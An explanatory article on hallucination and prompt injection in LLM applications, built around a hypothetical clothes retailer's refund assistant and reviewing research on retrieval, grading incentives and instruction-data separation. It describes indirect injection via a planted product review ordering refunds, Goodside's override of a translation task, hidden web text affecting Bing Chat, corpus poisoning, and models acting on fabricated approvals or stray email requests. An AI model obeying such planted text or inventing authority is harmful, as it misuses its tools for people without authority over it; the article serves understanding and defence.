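# Hallucination and Prompt Injection as Linked Failures of LLM Applications

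## What the model reads, and the two ways it can go wrong

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a large body of text to produce new text piece by piece, with each piece depending on everything before it. Companies usually offer customers a model as part of an LLM application, which is software that combines the model with instructions, documents, saved notes and tools to do a job for a user. Examples include a shop's support chat and a coding assistant that edits files.

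An LLM application can fail by stating things that nothing supports, which researchers call hallucination. It can also fail by obeying text from someone with no authority over it, which is called prompt injection. Security specialists mostly study injection, while people who work on accuracy mostly study hallucination, and the official lists keep the two apart. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that ranks software security risks, put prompt injection first in its 2026 list for LLM applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that it ranked first for the third year running, despite fairly few recorded incidents. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* shows misinformation as a separate entry further down the list. Whether the two failures share a cause matters for defence, because one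 remedy might then work against both.

### One question, from message to reply

A hypothetical online clothes retailer has a support assistant. The developers have given it standing instructions to answer from the company's own documents, refund only within 30 days of purchase, and issue refunds of up to £200 without asking staff. The documents are policy pages, product pages with customer reviews, and notes the assistant saved after earlier chats. A customer writes that a coat she bought for £120 41 days ago does not fit and that she would like her money back.

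Before passing her message to the model, the application searches the collection. Its developers have already cut every document into chunks of about a paragraph, and a smaller model has turned each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The application makes an embedding of the question too and compares it with each chunk's. A common measure is the inner product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Real lists have hundreds of numbers, but in an example with three, a question with the embedding (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) scores 0.94 against a chunk about returns with the embedding (0.8, 0.2, 0.5), and 0.26 against a chunk about gift cards with the embedding (0.1, 0.9, 0.2).

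The retailer's application keeps the five chunks with the highest scores. Suppose they are these:

- the returns page, with the 30-day rule
- a paragraph on how long a refund takes to reach a card
- the exchange page, which allows a swap for another size within 60 days
- a customer's review complaining about the fit of the coat
- a saved note from an earlier chat about a late parcel

The score measures only how closely a passage's subject matches the question, not whether the passage is true or who wrote it. A stranger's review will outrank the policy page whenever its wording is closer to the question.

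Next the application assembles the context, which is all the text the model reads before it produces its next output. Here the context contains the standing instructions, the five passages and the customer's message. Labels known as roles mark where each part came from. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes what the labels are supposed to mean. System text comes from the developers and outranks the user's messages. User text comes from outside and needs a response. Tool text is outside material that the model should use but never obey. The model receives the labels and their contents as one continuous stream of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Some developers send retrieved passages under the tool label, while others paste them into the user's message, where no role separates the customer's words from a reviewer's.

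The model writes a reply from this stream. A good reply tells the customer that 41 days is past the refund limit and offers her an exchange. Such an answer is grounded, meaning that a passage in the context supports every claim in it. The model can also write a tool call, a structured request that ordinary software carries out, and one of the calls available in this application pays a refund. The model should not make that call here. The £200 limit would not block the refund, because £120 is below it. Unless the refund software checks the purchase date itself, whether the refund is paid depends on how the model interprets its context.

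Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave this arrangement its name, usually shortened to RAG. They split a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words and retrieved the top 5 or 10 for each question during training. Their system joined each passage to the question separately and then combined the results (this is the simpler of their two versions):

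p(answer | question) ≈ Σ p(passage | question) × p(answer | question, passage)

The sum runs over the retrieved passages, each weighted by a probability that grows with its retrieval score. Applications like the retailer's usually drop the weighting and put all the passages into one context. How much each passage counts then depends on the model.

Lewis and colleagues proposed retrieval partly to reduce hallucination, and it did help. They had people compare 452 pairs of machine-written quiz questions, with one question in each pair from the RAG system and the other from a similar model without retrieval. The raters judged the RAG question more factual in 42.7% of pairs and the other question more factual in 7.1%. But the RAG system could also draw on what the model had learned in training. On one set of factual questions, it still answered correctly 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage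 contained the answer. That is useful for trivia but risky for a retailer's refund policy, because the model's training text very probably included the return rules of many other shops.

### What counts as a hallucination

In the broad sense, a hallucination is output that presents as fact something false, or something that the material supplied to the model does not support. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes factuality hallucinations, which conflict with what is known about the world, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the input. If the assistant invents a bankruptcy for the coat's manufacturer, that is a factuality hallucination. Quoting a 90-day exchange period is a faithfulness hallucination if the page in the assistant's context gives 60 days.

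An older classification separates intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the input, from extrinsic ones, which add something the input neither supports nor refutes. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary that says the regulator rejected the vaccine contains an intrinsic hallucination.

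*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination as inconsistency with the input or the training data, and treats factual error as a separate problem. In one of its examples, a document places the 2024 Olympics on Mars. A model that answers "Paris" when asked where the Games took place according to that document has hallucinated, although Paris is correct. The paper draws this distinction partly for practical reasons. Checking truth requires an authority outside the system, and people may dispute which one to use. The remedies also differ, since abstention, which means declining to answer when the evidence is insufficient, stops a model from inventing things but doesn't supply the facts it lacks. The definition a benchmark adopts also shapes what it measures, a point that *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) makes about the whole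 field.

The dispute over the definition has practical consequences for a RAG application. Suppose the retailer shortened its exchange period last week and nobody updated the page, so the assistant still quotes 60 days. The answer is false but fully grounded in the page, which makes it a hallucination under the broad definition but not under Bang and colleagues' definition. Software that compares answers with retrieved passages would not flag it.

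### Where prompt injection got its name

Prompt injection is text written to make a model follow instructions that the writer has no authority to give. The term had appeared on Twitter in May 2022, but it spread after *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) proposed it as the name for a weakness that Riley Goodside had just demonstrated. Goodside asked GPT-3 to translate text that contained an instruction, and GPT-3 followed the instruction instead of translating the text.

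Willison explained that developers building on GPT-3 joined the user's text onto the end of a fixed instruction, so the model received a single string. He compared this to SQL injection, an old attack on databases. When a careless program builds a database command by joining strings, an attacker can type a second command into a box meant for a name. Programs can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the data separately. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but in April 2023 he added a note that it looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the current architecture.

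In Goodside's demonstration the user was also the attacker, which makes it direct prompt injection. The coat customer would be attempting it if she wrote her message as though a manager were overriding the 30-day rule. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) describes attacks by someone other than the user. Greshake and colleagues argued that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions, so an attacker can put instructions where an application is likely to find them. They called this indirect prompt injection. The instructions arrive in a document, a web page or a tool result, and the user may be innocent. They tested the idea on real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat, where text on a web page affected the model when it read the page, even though the user could not see the text. In applications with tools, such text could influence which other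 software the model called and how. Greshake and colleagues also noted that the method takes less technical skill than other attacks on machine learning, and almost no knowledge of the model.

OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* defines the term more loosely, as any prompt that alters a model's behaviour or output in unintended ways. This includes accidents and leaves out authority, which seems a mistake, because authority makes the difference in practice. The customer may ask the assistant for a refund, but a stranger who addresses the same request to the assistant in a product review has no authority to make it.

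### Four routes to a wrong answer

A model sometimes acts on a fabricated instruction, which is an order, permission or rule that nobody gave. This failure doesn't fit neatly under either hallucination or prompt injection. It isn't injection, because no attacker is involved. But as with injection, the harm comes from following an instruction, and the reply may contain no false statement. All of these cases can be classified by whether the bad content is a claim or an instruction, and whether an outsider planted it or the model made it up.

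| | The model made it up | An outsider planted it |
|---|---|---|
| **A claim** | Hallucination: the assistant tells the customer that coats have a 45-day refund period, which appears in none of the five passages. | Corpus poisoning: a fake review asserts that the shop now refunds for 60 days, the search retrieves it, and the assistant repeats it. |
| **An instruction** | Fabricated instruction: the assistant pays out £120 on the strength of a manager's approval that no manager gave. | Prompt injection: a review contains an order, addressed to the assistant, to refund anyone who asks, and the assistant pays. |

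Corpus poisoning means planting passages in a document collection so that the search retrieves them and they change the answer. *Adversarial Threat Vectors and Risk Mitigation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) lists data poisoning and prompt injection as separate attacks. The distinction matters because they require different checks. A claim can be checked against evidence, such as the returns page, but checking an instruction means asking whether its source has the authority to give it. Evidence about coats can't establish whether a reviewer may order a refund.

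There is no sharp boundary between claims and instructions. "The refund period is 45 days" is a false claim when it appears in a reply, but if the assistant then pays a refund because of it, the assistant has treated it as a rule. A passage can also be false without anyone intending to deceive, as with the out-of-date exchange page.

### The proposed link, and what would test it

In all four refund cases, the assistant acts on content without reliably tracking who said it and what supports it. This is the proposed link between hallucination and prompt injection. It describes the behaviour well, but the claim that poor tracking causes both failures needs evidence, because the same behaviour can have other explanations. A model might recognise that a passage came from a stranger and comply anyway. Ye and colleagues point out that studies of output alone cannot distinguish this from a mistake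 about the source, though their own measurements inside models favour the mistake. A model might also keep good track of its sources and still guess when they don't contain the answer.

In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) report the most direct test so far of whether models track who said what. They borrowed a task that psychologists use to find out whether people can tell what they saw from what they imagined. They gave six openly available models a series of word pairs. In half the pairs the model copied a second word that was supplied, and in the other half it produced the second word itself. They then asked where each second word had come from. When the question came right after the pair, every model recognised its own words every time. When the models had to work through the whole series first, accuracy fell to 66.4% for supplied words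 and 47.6% for the models' own, compared with 50% for guessing.

Those two figures need to be read together, because a model that can't tell the two kinds of word apart but tends to answer "supplied" will score well on supplied words and badly on its own. That is roughly what most of the models did. Without feedback on their answers, they had almost no ability to distinguish the two, though Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, was a clear exception. The errors were also in the more worrying direction, since on average the models credited slightly more than half of their own words to someone else.

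These results on word pairs may not carry over to an application that issues refunds. The six models belong to two families that are well behind the current leaders, and Ranjan and colleagues acknowledge that retrieved documents and tool outputs remain untested. The task also didn't require the models to act on a mistaken attribution. A stronger test would improve one model's tracking of sources and check whether it then invents less and obeys fewer injections. If it only obeyed fewer injections, the link between the two failures would be little more than a resemblance.

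Even if hallucination and injection are linked, only injection needs an adversary. Greshake and colleagues noted in 2023 that search chatbots were already making factual mistakes without adversarial prompting. An attacker can watch what happens and try again, so the same failure rate has different consequences for injection. If an assistant invents a policy in 1% of ordinary chats, about one customer in a hundred gets a wrong answer. If an attack has a 1% chance of success per attempt, and the attempts are independent, someone who makes a hundred of them has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A real attacker will do better, because she adjusts her attempts based on earlier results. Planted claims are like injections in this respect, even though they contain no instructions, because whoever wrote the fake review can reword it until the search retrieves it.

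## Why models state things their sources do not support

A model can invent things without any attacker. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) report that in May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, and their explanation has become the usual starting point for discussing why this happens. They argue that early training makes some false statements statistically unavoidable, and that later training leaves many of them in place because developers compete on tests that reward guessing.

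### Writing text and judging it

Pretraining, the early stage of training, fits a model to a huge body of text so that the model assigns a probability to any text it might produce. Some of the model's errors are copied from mistakes in that text, but Kalai and colleagues show that a model would produce errors even if the training text contained no mistakes.

They compare writing with a task that looks easier, which is telling valid statements from invalid ones. Take a set of plausible statements, some of them valid and the rest errors. Build a test in which half the items are valid statements, appearing as often as they do in real text, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can serve as a judge on this test. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above a threshold, which is 1 divided by the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. The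 mistakes it makes as a judge then set a minimum for the errors it makes as a writer:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − (number of valid statements ÷ number of possible errors) − δ

The last term, δ, measures calibration. It is the gap between how often the model produces statements above the threshold and how often such statements occur in real text.

The factor of 2 arises because errors make up half of the test. If the judge accepts an error, the model gives that error a probability above the threshold, so it writes the error at least that often, while the error's share of the test is only half the threshold. The judge can also reject valid statements. A calibrated model writes low-probability statements about as often as they appear in real text, but when errors far outnumber valid statements, the valid ones can account for only a little of that writing, so the rest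 must be errors.

As an example of the bound, suppose the training text never gives a person's birthday, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects them all, including the true one, and gets half the test wrong. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is then 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

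A model with a large δ can avoid the errors that the bound would otherwise require. For example, a model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated because real text seldom consists of that answer. Pretraining pushes models away from this solution, since whenever δ is above zero, scaling some of the probabilities up or down would fit the training text better. The bound therefore describes models just after pretraining, and Kalai and colleagues deny that it makes hallucination inevitable. A system that used a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate.

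Another theorem seems to contradict them, but most of the conflict disappears once a model is allowed to abstain. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* summarises a proof that every computable language model must hallucinate. The proof uses diagonalisation, which means it defines the correct answers so that they differ somewhere from whatever the model outputs. It allows each question exactly one correct output, so "I don't know" counts as a hallucination unless it happens to be that output. The proof also gives a developer little idea of which questions will go wrong, whereas the bound from Kalai and colleagues gives a better one.

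### Facts that appear only once

A model can learn the patterns of spelling and grammar from examples and apply them to new cases, but it can't work out a birthday missing from its training text, because birthdays follow no pattern. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) links the error rate on such arbitrary facts to the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. The 2025 paper extends this result to cover questions and "I don't know" answers. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts right after pretraining.

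An old estimate by Alan Turing explains why facts seen once predict errors on facts never seen. It uses the share of items seen once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next item will be new. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species on her list, there is roughly a 20% chance that the next bird will belong to a species she hasn't recorded. Similarly, a text with many birthdays that appear once probably leaves out many others, and the model has to guess those.

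The full theorem subtracts some corrections. With *s* for the share of facts seen once and *N* for the number of training examples, it holds with at least 99% probability that

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For a calibrated model trained on 100 million examples, the corrections lower the 20% by about 2 percentage points. With one million examples, they lower it by about 12 points, so the simple version of the rule works well only for very large training sets.

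Training text repeats country capitals constantly, so the theory correctly predicts that models will rarely get them wrong. It does not explain invented references to books and articles well. Authors publicise their work, so most titles should appear many times, yet models have been notorious for making references up. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this mismatch in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, and suggest that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database. They may well be right, but the rule about single appearances would not have predicted that unreliability. They also cite follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns (2025) as largely confirming the predicted relationship between single appearances, calibration and hallucination.

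Models also make errors unrelated to rare facts, such as miscounting letters. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The model receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens, which makes its letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

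The theory predicts that a model will get facts like the clothes retailer's refund rule wrong. The number of days is arbitrary, and it may appear on a single web page that the training text never included.

### Why guessing pays

After pretraining, developers train a model further, partly to stop it from stating falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues think this stage falls short because of how developers measure success. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess might win a point and can't lose one, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. Of the ten widely used tests the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit.

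They propose setting a confidence threshold *t* and telling the model about it. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A guess held with confidence *p* is then worth, on average,

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. At t = 0.75 a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3, as does the *Nature* version.) A guess held with 50% confidence is then worth 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1, whereas right-or-wrong grading values it at +0.5. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 and the same guess is worth −4.

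Teachers have long penalised wrong answers in exams, and the idea isn't new in machine learning. In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues add an emphasis on stating the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric, and on doing this in the popular tests instead of building separate ones for hallucination. They tried open rubrics on four leading models of 2025 with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They also tried a simple check against hallucination, in which the model answers twice, compares its answers, and abstains if they disagree. The table gives results without any stated penalty. Its percentages are calculated from the paper's rounded scores and may be off by a point.

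| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | No answer, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

The check cut wrong answers by about two-thirds in three of the four models and by a third in the other, Claude Opus 4.5. It also cut right answers in all four, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the question included the scoring rules, the check improved every model's score at every penalty tested. This included a penalty of zero, where the instructions ruled out abstaining and the model picked the better of its two answers.

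Stating the penalty helped somewhat even without the check. With a one-point penalty for wrong answers, explaining the scoring in the question raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. So the models can adjust how readily they guess, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check and would have done better by never answering.

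This experiment shows that the choice of score can decide whether a useful technique looks good or bad. It doesn't show that models trained under a different score would hallucinate less, which is the theory's most important claim. Vempala, who co-wrote the 2025 paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, described the work as "entirely theoretical" in a talk of the same title, and the *Nature* experiment only partly changes that. It seems plausible that developers choose models and training methods by their headline accuracy, but neither paper measures how strongly this affects hallucination. The *Nature* version also acknowledges a practical difficulty, which is that users hardly ever state a confidence threshold. The customer asking about her coat won't say how sure the assistant should be, so the retailer would have to decide for her.

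### What retrieval fixes, and what it leaves

Retrieval removes much of the need to guess. The retailer's 30-day rule may have appeared once in the training text or not at all, but if the search finds the returns page, the model only has to read it. Kalai and colleagues accept that retrieval reduces hallucination, but point out that their argument about grading also applies to RAG systems. When the search doesn't produce a clear answer, a model that has learned to guess will still tend to guess.

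The search can miss the relevant page entirely. Suppose the customer asks whether she can exchange a coat she bought in a clearance sale. The shop has a page on clearance items, but its wording differs from hers, so the search doesn't rank it in the top five. The model then has to recognise that something is missing, although nothing in its context indicates that the page exists.

Passages that are on the right subject but don't settle the question are harder to notice. The exchange page gives 60 days and doesn't mention clearance goods, while a customer's review mentions a clearance coat but not whether the shop took it back. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) separates this case from the others by asking whether the passages contain enough information for a definite answer, which a rater can judge without knowing the right answer. The paper found that the larger models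 of the time, including Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, did well when the passages were sufficient, but often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when they weren't. Smaller models often made mistakes or abstained even with sufficient passages.

Giving a model passages that are insufficient to answer a question can be worse than giving it none. Gemma, one of the smaller models, answered 10.2% of questions wrongly when it had no passages and 66.1% when it had insufficient ones. The related material apparently led the model to attempt many more answers but did little to help it get them right. These are old models, and the size of the effect may be very different today. Still, a developer who adds retrieval and then tests only on questions that the documents answer will miss this kind of failure.

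When the passages leave a gap, the model can also fill it from training. Plenty of shops refuse to exchange clearance goods, so the assistant might write that customers have 60 days to exchange an item unless they bought it in a clearance sale. The first half comes from the retailer's page and the second from the habits of other shops, and nothing in the sentence marks the join. Such a guess will sometimes be right, as Lewis and colleagues found when no retrieved passage contained the answer. A developer who bans all outside knowledge loses those answers too. (Passages that are themselves false, or that contradict what the model learned in training, raise different problems, because an attacker can plant them.)

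Mala, Gezici and Giannotti, in *Disentangling Faithfulness Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, attribute hallucinations in RAG systems mainly to the model that writes the answer, with poor retrieval making them worse by supplying incomplete or misleading material. The distinction helps identify what to fix. The retailer should work on its search if the clearance page never reached the context, but a better search won't help if the page was there and the assistant misread it.

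Finally, a model can cite a real passage that doesn't support its claim. A link to the exchange page after the sentence about clearance goods would make the answer look checked, and a busy customer probably won't open it. Lawyers met this problem early, in legal research software that some vendors claimed had eliminated hallucination or guaranteed reliable citations through retrieval. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues, based mainly at Stanford, tested these claims by putting just over 200 legal questions to three commercial tools and to GPT-4 without retrieval. Some questions asked for general research, some asked for simple facts, some depended on a particular court or date, and some contained a false premise. The group counted a response as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support what it said, and as incomplete if it was a refusal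 or gave no supporting source.

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33%, and GPT-4 on 43%. Retrieval had clearly helped, but the tools lawyers paid for were still often wrong or misleading.

The figures also show why a hallucination rate should be reported with an abstention rate. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had about the same hallucination rate, but Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, while Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete responses to more than 60%. Among complete answers, more than 40% of Ask Practical Law AI's were hallucinations, compared with about 20% of Lexis+ AI's. The products and their underlying models have since changed, so these numbers shouldn't guide a purchase today.

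### The same question in other words

Kalai and colleagues' account is mostly about guessing. A model that guesses should give different answers on different occasions, as DeepSeek-V3 did with the birthday. But models also make some mistakes every time, such as repeating a popular myth. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) separates these two kinds of error by asking 16 open models multiple-choice questions from eight benchmarks, each in several forms. Depending on the benchmark, the researchers shuffled the answer options, reordered the worked examples in the prompt, or had another model paraphrase the text.

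Changing the form hardly affected average accuracy but changed many individual answers. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters scored about 35% in every form, give or take half a point, but changed its answer to about 60% of the questions. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters had nearly the same accuracy and changed its answer to only 31%. The two models would score about the same on a standard benchmark, though the first was guessing far more.

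Ganesh and colleagues called an answer stable if two randomly chosen forms of the question produced it at least 80% of the time. On TruthfulQA, which collects common misconceptions, most of the errors were stable. On Med-HALT, many more were unstable. Stable errors limit what a change in grading could achieve, because a penalty for wrong answers only discourages low-confidence answers, and a model that has learned a misconception may be confident in it. Any check that looks for disagreement between a model's answers, including the one in the *Nature* experiment, also misses stable errors.

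Adding retrieval moved many questions into the group that models got right every time, but the remaining errors shifted overall from stable to unstable. Ganesh and colleagues traced this shift to the search. When they reworded a question, the search often returned a different document, significantly more so for questions with unstable answers. Rewording therefore changed which errors appeared by changing what the model read.

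Two of the retailer's customers with the same problem can therefore get different answers because one wrote "clearance" and the other wrote "reduced". A developer who tests each question in a single wording may see only the good answer. It is harder to say how large the effect would be in a real shop. Ganesh and colleagues used BM25, a search method that matches words, and the retailer's embeddings should handle synonyms better. The models they used were also old and fairly small. They didn't check that the automatic paraphrases kept the meaning of the originals, and a paraphrase that changes the question should retrieve something different.

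### Wrong answers and abstentions in 2026

A model answers some factual questions correctly, answers others incorrectly, and abstains on the rest. Published rankings often combine the shares of correct and incorrect answers in ways that are easy to misread.

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, measures accuracy and hallucination separately. The hallucination rate is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it doesn't get right. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, ranked first of all the models tested on accuracy but only 15th on avoiding hallucination.

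Live in the Future, a website and not the strongest source, reports similar results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, with a record accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of nearly 90%. That rate is the share of wrong answers among the 43% of questions the model didn't get right, so wrong answers made up at most 39% of the test.

The rate can also exaggerate the difference between two models. On SimpleQA, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 gave similar shares of wrong answers, 28% and 30%. But by the AA-Omniscience definition, Gemini's hallucination rate would be over 90% and Claude's just under half, because Gemini answered far more questions correctly and almost never abstained on the rest. The share of attempted answers that are wrong is more useful for deciding whether to trust a given reply. Gemini does better on that measure, with 28% to Claude's 45%.

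A model that is made to abstain less will usually give more right answers and more wrong ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a model answers 10 more questions in every hundred and gets 6 of them right, it gains 6 points when wrong answers and abstentions both score zero. It gains 2 points if each wrong answer loses 1 point, and loses 6 points if each wrong answer loses 3. A shop's AI assistant that can pass doubtful questions to staff is probably closer to the last case, since passing on a question takes a few minutes and a wrong promise about a refund may cost the shop £120.

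These tests mostly measure a model's recall, and an application with good documents relies less on recall. A low error rate on SimpleQA doesn't guarantee that the model will detect when the clearance page is missing. But the tendency to answer without enough evidence matters in both settings, and the 2026 results suggest that the most knowledgeable models still have it.

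## Why models obey text they were only meant to read

Suppose a reviewer complains about the coat's fit and, in the same review, orders the assistant to refund anyone who asks. The assistant should use the complaint as information and ignore the order.

Models can obey text they were only meant to read even when nobody is attacking them. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a simulated email program running on Phi-3, a fairly small model from Microsoft. The model was instructed to summarise emails and never to act on requests inside them. One email invited its reader to a team event and asked for a confirmation. The request was harmless and plainly meant for the owner of the inbox, but the model sent a confirmation itself.

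### Tags are part of the text

The role labels, which researchers usually call tags, are tokens in the same stream as everything else the model reads. Early language models had no reserved tags. A model that received a sum might reply with another sum, since that was a natural way for the text to continue. People therefore typed words such as "User" and "Assistant" in front of each part to show that an answer should follow. Developers later replaced these words with special tokens that the application inserts and users can't normally type. Ye and colleagues point out that roles have since come to serve more and more purposes, including security, that nobody planned for them.

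A model learns what the tags mean from many training examples in which text after a user tag gets a reply and text after a tool tag serves as information. It learns to give the tags some weight, but nothing in its design stops words under a tool tag from affecting the reply as a user's words would. Those words have to affect the reply somehow, or the assistant couldn't use the review. In a standard model, a word even starts with the same embedding whether it belongs to an instruction or to data. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes changing this as a defence.

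### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison hoped to borrow a fix from databases called the parameterised query. A program that looks up a customer's orders sends the database a command with a gap where the name goes, and sends the name separately. If someone types a command into the name box, the database just searches for a customer with that name, so the developer doesn't have to guess how an attacker might word a command.

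In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating prompt injection as a new kind of SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, its technical director for platforms research, wrote that a model has no inherent distinction between data and instructions and only ever predicts the next token. Many security staff learned their trade on web applications, and he was concerned that anyone who makes the comparison will expect a fix that removes prompt injection, which he thinks may never exist.

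David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" instead. In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its special powers for someone who doesn't have them. The shop's assistant fits because it can pay refunds and a reviewer can't. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that with an LLM they should assume some attacks will succeed and design the application to tolerate them.

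He is right that current models offer no guarantee like the one a parameterised query gives, but training can make them respond differently to instructions and data. David C lists such training among the approaches researchers are trying. Models separate the two only partially, unlike a database, which completely separates commands from values. Experiments can estimate how well a model does this.

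### How well models separate the two

Zverev and colleagues define the separation by treating a model as a function *g* with two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. They take a task *s*, some data *d* and a stray instruction *x*, and compare what happens when *x* sits with the data and when it sits with the task:

separation = average of D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) )

D is any measure of how much the two sets of outputs differ, and the average is taken over many combinations of *s*, *d* and *x*. An ideal model would carry out *x* when it is part of the task and only process it when it is part of the data, so its outputs should differ a lot. A system that joins the instructions and the data into one string, as developers did with GPT-3 in 2022, scores zero because both arrangements produce the same string.

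To estimate this for real models, the researchers built SEP, a test of 9,160 items. Each item contains a stray instruction, and a single word in the output shows whether the model followed it. In one item, the task is to classify the mood of a paragraph about a product launch, and the stray instruction asks for the name of a group of crows. If "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the question about crows. Among the items where the model gives the telltale word when the stray instruction is in the task, the separation score is the share where it doesn't give the word when the instruction is in the data. If a model gives the word on 80 items when the instruction is in the task, and on 60 of those when it is in the data, its score is 20/80, or 25%.

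Nine models of the time scored between 13% and 73%, with GPT-4 at 21%. The top score is less impressive than it looks because it came from Gemma 2B, a very small Google model that carried out the stray instruction in only 37% of items even when the instruction was part of the task. Zverev and colleagues suspect that weaker models score well partly because they struggle to do two things at once. Telling GPT-4 which block of text to obey raised its score to 95%, though it still followed stray instructions in hundreds of items. GPT-4 may also have had an unfair advantage because it had helped to write the test.

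The low starting scores probably exaggerate the problem. The models had no separate input for data, so the test put the instructions in the system message and the data in the user's message. Models learn to answer users, so naming the crows was fairly reasonable.

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, avoided this ambiguity by putting contradictory instructions in the system and user messages. For example, the system message might require at least 10 sentences and the user message fewer than 5. Under OpenAI's published rules for its models, the developer's instruction should take priority in such a conflict. They combined 100 writing tasks with six kinds of contradiction, each in both directions, and gave the resulting 1,200 prompts to six models from 2024. When given only one of the two instructions, the models followed it 75% to 91% of the time. When the instructions conflicted,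 the models followed the system message in only 10% to 46% of cases on average.

Some of these failures had little to do with roles. When neither instruction had priority, all six models preferred lower case to capitals and more than ten sentences to fewer than five, and preferences like these often overrode the ranking. In other cases, the model mentioned the contradiction and still failed to follow the higher-priority instruction. Llama 3.1 70B mentioned it in 20% of its responses, and in those it followed the system message 31% of the time and the user 38%. When GPT-4o mentioned the contradiction, it followed the user less than 1% of the time, but in about half of those responses it satisfied neither instruction.

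Geng and colleagues then labelled the instructions in the prompt and stated which one took priority. Llama 3.1 70B obeyed the higher-priority instruction 76% of the time, up from 14%, and 80% of the time when the statement of priority was in the user's message. So the model could follow a ranking stated in the text, but had mostly failed to infer one from the tags alone.

### Reading roles from inside the model

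Geng and colleagues' results can't show whether the models mistook the source of a text or gave it the wrong weight, so Ye and colleagues looked at models' internal states. Each layer of a model produces a list of numbers for every token, called the token's hidden state. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property from those numbers, in this case the token's role.

To train such a probe, Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of general web text for each model and wrapped every passage in each of five tags in turn: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. The wording was the same in all five versions, so the probe could tell them apart only by the tag's effect on the hidden states. The researchers also controlled for the position of the text and left out the tag tokens themselves. Ordinary chats would have been poor training material because text that follows a user tag also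 sounds like a user, so a probe might learn to recognise questions and casual phrasing instead of the tags.

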